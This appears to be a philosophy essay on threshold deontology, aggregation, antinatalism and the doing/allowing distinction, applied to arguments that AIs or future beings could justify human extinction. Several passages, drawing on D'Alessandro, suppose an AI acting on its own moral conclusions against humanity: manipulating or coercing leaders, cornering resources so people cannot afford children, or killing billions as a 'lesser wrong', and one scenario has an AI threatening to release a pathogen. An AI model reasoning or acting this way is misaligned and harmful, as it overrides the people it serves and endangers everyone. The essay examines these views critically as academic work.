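Absolutists hold that no benefit, however large, can justify breaking certain constraints. On this view nobody may kill an innocent person to make room for happier beings, so the replacement argument fails. But D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), notes that strict views also forbid killing one innocent person to save a million. Many deontologists therefore prefer a moderate view, on which the reasons against harming people are much stronger, but not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for benefiting them. Threshold deontology is a related view, on which the constraint holds until enough is at stake.

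The American legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, killing one person to save 999 is wrong but killing one to save a thousand is permissible, and it is hard to see why one more life should make that difference. A threshold also seems open to abuse. Someone who could save only 999 people by killing one might lure a passer-by into danger to reach the threshold.

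Threshold deontologists can answer the passer-by case. A person can't justify breaking a constraint by citing a danger he created for that purpose, just as an arsonist can't justify stealing a ladder by citing the fire he set.

The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. One reply is that the boundary is vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain, but we can still recognise clear cases on either side. Alexander could answer that killing somebody is either permissible or not, so a vague boundary is of little use for deciding what to do. A better reply is that moral theories need weights somewhere. People think a broken leg is worse than a headache without being able to say how many times worse, and nobody concludes that the comparison is meaningless. Absolutists cannot forbid every act that might cause serious harm, because almost everything we do has some tiny chance of causing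 it, and D'Alessandro points out that any probability cut-off they choose will also be arbitrary.

### A worked threshold

The exact threshold matters little for omnicide. Suppose that killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least *k* others, where *k* is greater than 1, and that the same ratio applies to larger numbers. Killing *n* people is then permissible only if it saves at least *kn* others.

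There are about 8.2 billion human beings, and a person cannot be both killed and saved, so at most 8.2 billion − *n* people remain to be saved. The killing can meet the condition only if

*kn* ≤ 8.2 billion − *n*,

which means that

*n* ≤ 8.2 billion ÷ (*k* + 1).

| Lives saved per person killed (*k*) | Most people anyone could be permitted to kill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 1.37 billion |
| 1,000 | about 8.2 million |
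| 1,000,000 | about 8,200 |

These are upper limits, and other moral considerations could lower them. Since *k* is greater than 1, the limit is always less than half of humanity. Killing all 8.2 billion people would require saving more than 8.2 billion, but no living humans would be left to save. So on a threshold view, benefits to people alive today cannot justify omnicide. Any justification would have to rest on benefits to AIs or future beings.

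AIs that already exist are the harder case for the deontologist. Suppose that digital persons have full moral status, that a catastrophe threatens them, and that killing all humans is the only way to save them. If *k* is 1,000, saving 8.2 trillion of them would meet the condition. That number is more plausible than it sounds because digital persons would be easy to copy, although Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy may not count as a new person. A threshold deontologist could object that there would almost certainly be another way to save them, such as sharing resources, or that the builders had created the danger themselves. If neither objection applied, she would have to accept that killing all humans might be permissible, unless she had another reason for refusing to count the AIs together.

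This would be a rescue, but successionists mostly have in mind beings who do not exist yet. If creating a happy being counts as much as saving somebody's life, the threshold does not protect us. D'Alessandro mentions estimates of 10<sup>23</sup> or even 10<sup>38</sup> possible future beings. Even the smaller number is about 12 trillion times the present human population, so killing us all to create that many beings would be permissible unless *k* exceeded about 12 trillion. Giving created lives a small weight makes little difference. If *k* is 1,000 and each created life counts for only one ten-billionth as much as a life saved, 10<sup>23</sup> of them would still meet the threshold.

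A deontologist therefore has to say that creating happy beings doesn't count towards the threshold. The usual explanation is that possible people have no claim to be created, so nobody is worse off if we fail to create them. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict refusal to consider anyone but existing people would leave us with no reason to limit climate change for future generations. But a less strict deontologist can say that people who will exist have claims against us, and even that creating a happy person is good, while denying that doing so could justify a killing. For example, wanting a baby may give a couple an excellent reason to look for a bigger flat, but it doesn't permit them to kill a neighbour to get one.

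### Refusing to add up benefits

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's benefits. John Taurek argued in 1977 that if many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine, because each person suffers only her own pain. Similarly, if a trillion AIs are each happy, nobody enjoys a trillion times as much happiness. On this view, the enormous total happiness that the successionist would kill us to create is not a benefit to anyone.

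Taurek's view also implies that there is no greater reason to save five strangers than to save one, which most people find hard to accept. D'Alessandro says that people who share Taurek's starting point might save the larger group anyway, toss a fair coin, hold a lottery weighted by the numbers, or save whichever group they like. He adds that in a choice between extinction and the loss of half the population, a weighted lottery gives only 2:1 odds against extinction. This example seems unfair to Taurek, because everyone who dies in the smaller catastrophe would die in the larger one too, so preventing extinction is better for half of humanity and worse for nobody. A lottery is needed only if different people would die in each case. But if one stranger would die in one case and everyone else in the other, a fair coin would still give everyone else only a 50% chance of survival.

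Scanlon's view is less extreme. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or two, he thinks the rescuers should go to the two, because otherwise the second swimmer could complain that her presence had made no difference. But he does not think small benefits can add up to outweigh a serious harm. In his best-known example, Jones, who works at a television station, is receiving painful electric shocks, and the station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it must free him, however many people are watching. The American philosopher Frances Kamm similarly holds that curing one person's sore throat should not decide which of two other people we save from death. On views of this kind, which philosophers call partial aggregation, harms can together outweigh another harm only if each is comparable to it. In D'Alessandro's example, enough cases of permanent paraplegia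 might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

Critics reply that many small steps could lead from deaths to headaches. Enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, enough lost hands might outweigh a case of paraplegia, and so on down to a mild pain. Defenders of partial aggregation have to stop this sequence at some point, so they may face a form of Alexander's problem.

Under partial aggregation, it would be wrong to kill us to give a trillion AIs a slightly nicer afternoon. The view would protect us less if trillions of existing AIs needed saving from death, because their losses would be comparable to ours. It also does not deal with a single AI that has more at stake than any of us. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one being outweighing a person with many beings doing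 so together. The distinction matters here because comparing individuals one at a time would favour an AI that could look forward to ten thousand blissful years over a nurse who could look forward to forty ordinary ones.

The deontologist then needs to say that the right not to be killed does not depend on who has more to gain. A surgeon may not kill a man of eighty to give his heart to a girl of eight, although she has much more life ahead of her. A case from the philosopher David Chalmers gives this view some support. He imagines conscious, intelligent beings who never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion, and thinks it would be wrong to kill them for a trivial benefit to a creature with feelings. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Mogensen agreed. If they are right, a being can have moral standing without being able to enjoy anything. But the case does not show that it would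 be wrong to kill these beings for a large benefit.

### Killing one innocent person to save everyone

Suppose an AI will release a pathogen tonight, killing every human being, and will shut down only if a certain night porter dies. The porter has done nothing wrong and knows nothing about the threat. An engineer can shoot him.

An absolutist has to say that the engineer must not shoot. He can point out that if she refuses, the AI's builders will be responsible for the deaths and she will not have killed anybody. He can add that people who believe they must murder someone to save the world are nearly always mistaken. That is a good reason to distrust such beliefs, but it doesn't explain why the shooting would be wrong if the engineer really knew that it was necessary.

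The absolutist's position is especially hard to accept because the porter will die of the pathogen anyway, so shooting him deprives him of only one evening. The absolutist has to let 8.2 billion people, including the porter, die to avoid taking that evening from him.

Even someone who refuses to add up different people's losses can permit the shooting in this case, because each other person stands to lose far more than the porter does. But suppose the porter is immune to the pathogen and would live on alone. Then he stands to lose as much as anyone else, so no single person has a stronger complaint than his. A strict follower of Taurek can't justify shooting him by saying that he is outnumbered. The refusal to add losses was supposed to protect humanity from the AIs, but here it would also protect the porter, even though everyone else would die.

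A moderate deontologist can permit the shooting in both versions, much as most people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people towards one. Shooting the porter kills one person and saves almost 8.2 billion, which is enough for any *k* that anyone is likely to propose. The moderate can add that the engineer infringes the porter's claim and so owes his family an apology and perhaps compensation.

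A successionist might ask why, if the engineer may kill one person to save eight billion, he may not kill eight billion to bring 10<sup>23</sup> beings into existence. The moderate answers that the eight billion people exist and will lose their lives if the engineer does nothing, whereas the 10<sup>23</sup> beings will lose nothing if nobody creates them.

### Extinction without killing

Some deontological principles might favour an empty world even though they forbid killing anyone to get there. D’Alessandro raises this problem because he doubts that an AI that follows deontological rules would be safe. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children, and he thinks that moderate deontologists face an especially strong argument for it:

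1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is impermissible.

This argument requires only that the good in a typical life doesn't outweigh the bad by a huge margin, which is much easier to believe than the claim Benatar's own argument relies on, that most human lives are very bad. Some philosophers reach the same conclusion by arguing that a child cannot consent beforehand to the serious harms that come with being alive.

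The constraint against killing would normally keep an AI that accepted the argument from exterminating us merely to stop us having children. But D'Alessandro thinks it might permissibly persuade a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else. Or it might buy up so much of the world's resources that people could no longer afford children. He also considers the view, held by some philosophers, that a person may commit a few wrongs now to keep herself from committing many more later. An AI that held this view and expected people to use it to create 10<sup>23</sup> new beings might decide that killing about 10<sup>10</sup> of us was the lesser wrong.

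The third premise is the weakest step in the argument for antinatalism. The idea that harms count for much more than benefits is most plausible when one person suffers so that another can gain. When the same person gets both, we often accept a smaller surplus of benefit over harm. Parents may take a child on a skiing holiday that will probably involve bruises and tears, if she is likely to enjoy it overall.

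Antinatalists can reply with an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. A rich man drops gold bars from an aeroplane on people who have not agreed to it, and one breaks somebody's arm. The victim may still have a complaint even if he is better off overall. But this case differs from procreation, because the victim already existed and the rich man could have left him as he was, whereas a child who has not been conceived has no existing condition for her parents to leave unchanged.

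The philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply to a related argument may also help. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that deontologists seem committed to doing almost nothing. Even a trip to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive, and so which people come to exist, making the shopper a partial cause of every harm in those people's lives. Unruh answers that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it if the behaviour does not increase anyone's prior risk of suffering harm. D'Alessandro thinks this is the correct response. It might also apply to parents, since before a child exists there is nobody whose risk they could increase. An antinatalist would probably say that parents raise the child's risk from zero.

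Even if having children were wrong, an AI would not be entitled to use every means of stopping us, because people have claims against being manipulated as well as killed. D'Alessandro replies that manipulation is hard to distinguish from extremely skilful persuasion, and that a choice to die out under such pressure could be a tragedy even if it were in some sense voluntary.

D'Alessandro expects that most deontologists who found that their principles favoured extinction would conclude that they had made a mistake. He does not claim that people who defend these theories must accept that extinction is permissible. He worries that an AI would follow the rules without reconsidering.

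He considers weakening the rule so that harms count only twice as much as benefits (*k* = 2), but fears that this would bring the theory too close to consequentialism. Even under the weaker rule, nobody could justify killing more than about 2.7 billion people for the sake of the rest, or killing everyone for the sake of human beings now alive.

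## What separates doing harm from allowing it

The official in the opening case says that he kills nobody and only lets people die, so the limits on killing worked out above are of little use against him. Whether he is right depends on what separates doing harm from allowing it. A man may drown because somebody held his head under water, or because somebody on the bank did not throw him a rope. Either way, he would have lived if that person had acted differently. Nearly everyone still sees a difference between the two cases, but philosophers have found it hard to say what it is.

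Doing harm and allowing it are probably two ways of causing it, so we probably can't distinguish the person who holds him under from the person on the bank by saying that only the first causes his death. People can cause things by failing to act. If Ruth goes away for August without arranging for anyone to water her tomatoes, her neglect causes them to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most widely accepted theories of causation have this implication. On one of them, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first, and the tomatoes would not have died without Ruth's neglect.

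We may also be inclined to use "killing" for the cases we condemn. Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences* (1980), pointed out that whether we say someone killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was her job. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that moral judgements affect how people classify behaviour more generally. But if "killing" already implies wrongdoing, the official can't argue that he did nothing wrong because he killed nobody. A useful account has to classify his conduct before we decide whether to blame him.

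### Four differences that do not match it

Four other differences often go together with this one, and people easily mistake them for it.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is separate from the distinction between intended and unintended harm. A driver who fatally hits a cyclist she hasn't seen has killed him, though she meant no harm. An uncle who watches his nephew drown so that he can inherit the nephew's money has only let him die, though he wanted him dead. Intention may still matter in its own right, as the doctrine of double effect holds.

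Another possible difference is how hard the harm was to avoid. Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, observes that it is generally easier to leave a railway gate alone than to close one, since closing it may mean sprinting to reach it or straining to move it. But not killing someone can be hard too. If the brakes fail on a light vehicle, its driver may need all his strength to cling to a tree and keep it from rolling into a pedestrian. And preventing a death can take only a second, as with throwing a lifebelt or giving the official's instruction.

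The distinction also doesn't depend on whether the harm was certain or only probable. A woman who puts small doses of poison in her husband's dinners kills him if he dies of it, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. Someone who is the only person able to water a plant, and doesn't, merely allows it to die, even though its death was certain. At low probabilities, the word "kill" becomes misleading. In one of Bennett's examples, a man opens a gate at a level crossing, which raises someone's chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10%, and the train hits her. Bennett says that the man has not killed her. But she died because of something he did, not something he failed to do. A builder whose AI had only a 10% chance of killing everyone might likewise object to the word "killer", but that would not show that he merely allowed what happened.

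The difference between action and inaction comes closest to the difference between doing and allowing harm. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot thought that it was still not quite the right one. Elsewhere she gave the example of an actor who fails to turn up for a performance, and so spoils it rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Conversely, a woman who rings her lawyer to cancel a regular payment to a starving child acts, but she seems only to let the child starve. These cases are more controversial than the others, because Quinn and Bennett both build their accounts on something close to the difference between action and inaction.

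### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Counterfactual accounts distinguish doing from allowing by what would have happened without the agent, the person whose conduct is in question. On the simplest account, which the American philosopher Shelly Kagan considered, the agent did the harm if it would not have occurred had he never existed, and allowed it if it would have occurred anyway. This works for the drowning man, who would have lived if the person who held him under had never existed, but would have drowned even without the person on the bank.

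Kagan, who was trying to discredit the distinction, used a story to show that this test fails. A king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses and the young man starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and would not have starved, so the test implies that the new king killed him, when he clearly only let him die. The test can go wrong in the same way with the official, because if he had never been born, somebody else would have his job and might have cut the power.

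The test also has to be about a particular harm, not how well off the victim is overall. In another of Kagan's cases, a king stabs his queen in the leg while saving her from choking. She is better off than she would have been without him, but he still harmed her by stabbing her.

A better test might ask what would have happened if the agent had been absent, rather than if the agent had never existed. If the new king had been away hunting, his brother would still have starved, so this test correctly implies that the king let him die. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objects with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures somebody to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way and at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to take over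 does not make Franz's conduct any less wrong. The company mentioned earlier, which pleads that a rival's AI would soon have killed everyone anyway, is in Franz's position. Even if the plea is true, it doesn't show that the company merely allowed the deaths.

The philosopher Alan Donagan suggested something like imagining that the agent had briefly lost the power to act, perhaps by falling asleep. But Hans would presumably step in for a sleeping Franz too. Bennett raised a different objection. In his example, Henry has a muscular spasm that he can barely control, and he holds his hand down to stop it from jerking up and hitting a button that sets off an alarm. If he had been asleep, the alarm would have gone off, so on Donagan's test Henry keeps it silent, though he seems only to refrain from setting it off.

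The distinction between doing and allowing harm disappears if we change as little as possible and ask whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had not reacted exactly as he did. For example, Peter watches Maude drown. She would have lived if he had not refused to save her, so on this test he counts as drowning her.

The philosopher Fiona Woollard, in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, traces much of the trouble to a false assumption behind all these tests, that someone who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Suppose that Franz could do nothing to stop Hans, so the prisoner will die whatever Franz does. If Franz is the one who tortures the prisoner to death, Franz has still killed him.

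### Foot's harmful sequences

Foot's approach avoids this problem because it starts from what actually happened. We think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, which is why a coroner can say what somebody died of. Once we have identified the sequence, we can ask how a person was related to it. In the developed version of her account there are four possibilities, which a car on a slope above a cliff can illustrate:

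- Someone initiates the sequence if she pushes the parked car and it rolls over the edge.
- She sustains it if the car is slowing to a halt and she gives it another push.
- She enables it if she kicks away a rock that would have stopped the car.
- She forbears to prevent it if she could put a rock in the car's path and does not.

Initiating or sustaining harm counts as doing it, and forbearing to prevent harm counts as allowing it. Foot also classes enabling harm as allowing it, but many philosophers disagree.

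Foot didn't want to rely on the word "kill". Having someone killed is not strictly killing him, but she thought it seemed just the same morally. She therefore asked whether a person is "the agent" of a harm, meaning that he originates or sustains the sequence that leads to it.

She gives the example of a driver hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the tide. In one version, he has to leave behind a man who needs rescuing from another disaster, and the man dies. In the other, a man lies trapped on the narrow road, and the driver can reach the five only by driving over him. The choice is between one death and five in both versions, but in the first the driver lets a fatal sequence of events run its course, while in the second he would start one, because the man on the road is in no danger except from the jeep.

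The account also gives the right answer about Franz. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard 2008) explains why, using a similar case about two assassins. Whether Franz did harm depends on the sequence that actually led to the death, and the prisoner died of what Franz did to him. If Franz had stayed at home, a different sequence would have run from Hans to the prisoner, but it never took place.

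People have often taken Foot to mean that allowing harm requires a threat that already exists. Quinn objected with the example of a helpful man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it goes out. One day he has to rush off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has let his neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. Woollard replies in a survey that the sequence leading to the death must be suitably independent of the agent, but it doesn't matter when it starts. If a driver could free a man from the path of a boulder and doesn't, she lets him die, whether she passes him while the boulder is rolling or several hours before it starts.

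"Independent" is hard to define here. It can't mean that the man will die whatever she does, since he would live if she stopped to help. Woollard concludes that Foot's account is the most promising one available but is incomplete.

Sustaining is also hard to tell from enabling. In another of Woollard's examples, a heavy rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork. One branch is empty and a man is trapped in the other. Jones reaches through a hole in the roof and pushes the rock into the man's branch. He did not set the rock rolling, but he surely kills the man. Foot says that someone who sustains a sequence initiates a new stage of it, and this seems true of Jones. It is less clear why it isn't also true of someone who removes an obstacle from the rock's path.

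Some deaths don't result from a single sequence of events. Foot mentions a traveller who goes into the desert with two enemies, one of whom has bored a hole in his water barrel while the other has filled it with brine. She sets such complications aside, and thinks that some difficult cases might have no definite answer.

### Quinn's most direct contribution

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticised the views of Foot and Bennett. On his own account, a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. One contribution is more direct than a second if the second explains the harm only by explaining the first.

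In a case from Woollard's survey, a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she passes Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a boulder, and she doesn't stop. Her driving is an action, but it explains Charlie's death only because it explains why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is therefore an inaction, and she lets him die. If the boulder were instead blocking the road and she pushed it towards Charlie to get past, her most direct contribution would be the push, so she would be killing him.

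Franz's case is not a problem for Quinn's account, because Hans's plans make no difference to how directly Franz contributed. The account is less satisfactory on what counts as an action. Bennett pointed out that we can apply it only if we already know which behaviour counts as action. Woollard adds that Quinn does not explain why failing to help someone is not an action, or why pushing the boulder is not merely a failure to leave it where it was. Quinn thought the difference between acting and failing to act needed no further analysis.

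Woollard suggests using the counterfactual test to fill this gap. We ask whether the relevant fact about the rescuer's behaviour would still have been true if she had never existed, rather than whether Charlie would still have died. Pushing the boulder is an action, because it would not be true that she pushed it. Not freeing Charlie is an inaction, because it would still be true that she did not free him.

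Quinn also thought that a person can sometimes kill without acting, if an object acts for him. Suppose a passenger is on a train that is taking him to some drowning people he wants to save, and he notices a man tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train, but he chooses not to because he wants to reach the drowning people. Quinn thought that the passenger kills the man, since the train acts for the passenger when it crushes the man. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, Quinn would say that he had not killed anyone.

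This means that two passengers could sit still on the same train and watch it crush a man, and only one would be a killer, simply because they wanted different things. Quinn can answer the charge that he has confused doing harm with intending it, because the passenger who counts as a killer wants the train to keep going but does not want the man dead, and would be delighted to find the track clear. But it is still strange that whether someone killed a man should depend on why he left a train running. If Quinn is right, an official who leaves an AI running because he wants something from it may be doing harm even though he never touches it.

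### Bennett's possible movements

Bennett agreed with Quinn that the important difference is between what happens because a person did something and what happens because he did not. But he wanted to explain that difference without relying on words like "action" or "not". To show that these words are unreliable, he invented a verb, "ose", where to ose a gate is to not close it. An accident that occurred because the crossing keeper did not close the gate would then also have occurred because he osed it. Adding a word to the language can't turn a failure to act into an action, so the difference can't depend on which words we use.

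Bennett based the distinction between doing and allowing harm on the movements open to a person at the time. Let *m* be the share of those movements that would have led to the harm. The person is positively relevant to the harm if *m* is less than half and negatively relevant if *m* is more than half, which roughly correspond to doing and allowing it. If someone holds a man's head under water, *m* is tiny, because the man would have lived if the person had moved in almost any other way. If someone stands on the bank while a man drowns, *m* is close to 1, because hardly any of the ways he could have moved would have got a rope to the man.

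There are infinitely many possible movements on either side of the line, so Bennett measures *m* by comparing how specific the movements are instead of counting them. Drifting north-east at five miles an hour and drifting south-west at seven, with the same margins of error, are equally specific, so he gives them equal shares. Suppose John kicks away a rock that would have stopped a rolling vehicle. He could have dislodged it with any of a few dozen kinds of movement. Each of these has a near miss, in which John makes much the same movement but in slightly the wrong direction or at the wrong moment. Together the near misses have the same share as the successful kicks. But they are only a tiny part of everything John could have done without dislodging the rock, such as sitting down or scratching his ear. So *m* must be small, and John is positively relevant to the vehicle's destruction, whereas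 Foot would say that he merely enabled it.

The best-known objection concerns staying still. Henry is in a room full of fine metallic dust. If he stays still, some of it will settle and close an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will keep the dust in the air. Since almost everything Henry could do would save Bill, Bennett has to say that Henry is positively relevant to Bill's death if he stays still. Most people would say he merely lets Bill die. Quinn described the reverse case, in which any movement will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion. If Henry waves an arm, he seems to kill Bill, but almost any other movement would have had the same result, so Bennett has to call him negatively relevant.

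Bennett accepted what his account implied about the dust. He agreed that Henry "lets" it fall, and took this as a reason to prefer his own distinction to the one marked by "let". He later explained our reaction by pointing out that staying still is almost the only way to bring something about only in very contrived cases, so we are used to treating it as allowing. He also gave an example in which staying still does look like doing harm. A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. If he stays where he is, he surely kills her. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that staying still can never count as doing something. It doesn't help with the motion detector, because in that case Bill blows up when Henry waves his arm.

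In Howard-Snyder's other counterexample, an assassin named Sassan is preparing to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and could shoot Baxter, but he shoots Victor instead. Most of the other things Sassan could have done would also have led to Victor's death, so *m* is high and Sassan counts as negatively relevant, even though he clearly killed Victor.

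Bennett replied that Sassan may be positively relevant to Victor's dying when he did, since Victor would otherwise have died a little later. Howard-Snyder answered by changing the case so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same moment. Saying that Sassan is positively relevant to Victor's being killed by Sassan doesn't help, because the account is meant to determine whether Sassan killed him.

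According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard thinks that Bennett can avoid the problem by asking how many of Sassan's possible movements would have left it true that he fired at Victor, which is the relevant fact about his behaviour, rather than how many would have led to Victor's death. Most of those movements would not have fired the gun, so Sassan is positively relevant whatever Baxter was going to do.

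### Woollard's substantial facts

Woollard's own account returns to Foot's sequences and tries to say when a person's behaviour is part of one. According to *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Blair's (2015) review of her book, a person does harm if an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. Facts about what happened are substantial, but facts about what did not happen or was not there usually are not. Woollard treats these as conditions for a sequence rather than parts of it.

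If Anna pushes a car with somebody inside over a cliff, the chain of facts is that she pushes the car, it rolls over the edge, and it hits the ground. These are all positive facts, so she does harm. If the car is already rolling and she does not move a rock into its path, her behaviour is relevant to the harm only through two negative facts, that she did not move the rock and that no rock was in the way. Neither fact is substantial, so she merely allows the harm.

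A negative fact does count as substantial if it is contrary to what we normally take for granted. This lets Woollard deal with Foot's actor, because people take it for granted that actors turn up for their performances. It also covers a man who puts on an oxygen mask, walks into someone's house and switches on a device that sucks all the oxygen out of the air. The absence of oxygen that kills his victim is a negative fact, but we normally take it for granted that air contains oxygen, so he counts as doing harm. Woollard makes a further exception for barriers that belong to the victim.

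Blair doubts that the difference between doing and allowing harm can depend on what people take for granted. He imagines a war zone where armies have for several years used bombs that remove the oxygen from the surrounding air, so nobody finds this surprising anymore. On Woollard's account, the missing oxygen would no longer be a substantial fact, and a soldier who set off such a bomb would merely allow people to suffocate. People could then turn killing into letting die by killing this way often enough. Woollard could reply that "normal" means how the air is when nobody interferes with it, not how it usually is in a war zone. But then she would need to explain what counts as interfering, which is very close to what her account was supposed to explain.

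In another of Blair's cases, someone pushes a car down a slope towards a rock that would stop it. The rolling car starts a landslide that washes the rock away, and the car goes over a cliff with its driver. The absence of the rock is an ordinary negative fact, so it seems to break the chain from the push to the death, and the pusher seems merely to have allowed the death. Woollard suggested to Blair that the pusher still does harm, because the death would have depended on the push even if something else had removed the rock. Blair replies that this does not work for a stabbing. A knife in the heart kills by stopping the flow of blood to the brain. If the blood had stopped flowing for some other reason, the death would not have depended on the stabbing, but the stabber has obviously killed someone.

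Even Woollard's account may have some trouble with cases involving a second killer. She accepts that the victim might have died whatever the killer did, but she thinks some fact in the sequence leading to the death must depend on the killer's action. Blair imagines a man who fires a gun at Smith, when someone else would otherwise have fired the same gun by remote control at the same instant. The bullet would have left the barrel either way. Woollard suggests that if we look closely enough, we will always find something that depends on the man, such as the pressure of his finger on the trigger. Blair thinks one could always imagine a more elaborate mechanism that would have produced that fact without him.

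### Where the accounts agree

The table below applies each account in its original form. The counterfactual column uses the version in which the agent never existed. I assume that the train would have run without the passenger and that Hans would have done whatever else Franz did. For Bennett, "doing" stands for positive relevance and "allowing" for negative relevance.

| | Counterfactual | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | Woollard |
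|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing someone under water | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Not throwing a rope | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Not stopping the train, in order to arrive | Allowing | Allowing | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Franz torturing the prisoner when Hans would have done it | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Allowing | Doing |

The accounts agree about the first two rows, and most of the harm that people do or allow in ordinary life resembles one of these. They disagree only in unusual cases, such as when there is a second killer in reserve or when standing still sets off a bomb. They also disagree less about Franz than the table suggests, because Howard-Snyder and Woollard conclude that the counterfactual test is flawed, not that Franz might have merely allowed the death. In the train case, though, people can reasonably disagree about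 whether the passenger kills anyone.

We can therefore often tell doing from allowing without deciding which account is correct. An engineer who knowingly sets a lethal AI running does harm on every account that gives the right answer about Franz, even if a rival was about to do the same. An official who had no part in creating the danger and doesn't cut the power looks much more like the person on the bank. He is probably only allowing harm, unless he leaves the AI running because of something it will do for him.

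## Why doing harm is held to be harder to justify, and the attacks on that view

Even if the official only allows everyone to die, that helps his case only if allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it. Most people think it is. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* cites Foot's remark that we think it worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to buy the coat with money meant for Oxfam. But this belief could be mistaken, and it is puzzling because in both cases somebody dies who would have lived if the coat's owner had behaved differently.

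Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, points out that if we gave up the belief that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, morality would become either far more permissive or far more demanding. Most people think that a man may let Bob drown if a rescue would cost him his own life, but that he may not push Bob into the river to save himself. If doing and allowing were equally hard to justify, he would either be free to push Bob in or have to give up his life to rescue him. Deontologists would have a further problem, because they want to say that we should respect lives rather than just minimise deaths. *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* (2017) argues that nobody can state such a view without relying on some distinction of this kind.

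None of this proves the doctrine of doing and allowing, because some utilitarians accept that morality is extremely demanding, and deontologists may be wrong. The doctrine needs a positive justification, and philosophers have offered several.

### Foot on negative and positive rights

Foot argued that negative rights are stronger than positive ones. Doing harm interferes with the victim and so infringes a negative right, while allowing harm only withholds help and so infringes a positive right at most. Doing harm is therefore harder to justify than allowing it.

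In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2012), Liu objects that Foot never explains why negative rights are stronger than positive ones, but relies on our reactions to a few cases. Liu cites the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who suspects that a right not to be poisoned seems stronger than a right to be fed only because we already think killing is worse than letting die. If so, Foot's explanation is circular, because it relies on the belief it is meant to explain.

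The philosopher Kai Draper tried to fill this gap by appealing to autonomy, a person's control over his own life. A duty not to stab anyone leaves a man free to spend his evening almost any way he likes, while a duty to pull someone out of a canal requires him to be there, doing one particular thing. Positive rights, such as a right to be rescued, therefore usually restrict other people more than negative rights do. Liu replies that the same rule also protects the person it restricts, and asks why the burden of having to throw a lifebelt isn't balanced by the benefit of having one thrown to you when you are drowning. Draper could answer that autonomy matters more than wellbeing, but he would then have to explain why.

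Even if Foot is right that a positive right to help is weaker than a right not to be harmed, her argument justifies allowing harm only if the victim has no such positive right, or if the person who could help has a reason good enough to outweigh it.

### Quinn on having a say over one's body

Quinn accepted Foot's ranking of rights and tried to explain it. He first supposed that positive rights were stronger, which would mean that we should kill two people to save one. But the two would then be in mortal danger, so they would have positive rights to be saved, and together these would outweigh the one person's right. Quinn concluded that ranking positive rights higher was incoherent, although other philosophers have disputed this step.

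Quinn then supposed that negative and positive rights were equally strong, and returned to the man trapped on a road with five people in danger beyond him. If so, we could run the man over whenever other people stood to gain more than he stood to lose. When he stood to lose more, killing him would be wrong, but weighing the losses against the gains would already explain why, and his refusal would add nothing. Quinn thought that such a man had no real say over his body, which would seem "to belong to the human community" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He concluded that negative rights must be stronger than positive ones, because a person's body is his own only if his say over it can outweigh other people's greater needs.

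This argument depends on people being able to waive the right. If a surgeon wronged a willing patient as much as an unwilling one, the patient would have no say in the operation. It is also impossible for everyone to have a say over everything. If Susan wants to marry Paul and he does not want to marry her, morality cannot give precedence to both wishes.

Howard-Snyder objected that we could divide rights in other ways, such as between children and adults or between the upper and lower halves of the body, and always give one set precedence. That would be arbitrary, but she could not see that Quinn's rationale was any better, because he had not identified anything about negative rights that made them especially worth respecting. A defender of Quinn might say that precedence for the upper half would leave our legs at everyone's disposal. But a drowning woman whom nobody helps has little say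 over what happens to her body either. Quinn needs to explain why disregarding her wishes by pushing her in is worse for her than disregarding them by leaving her there.

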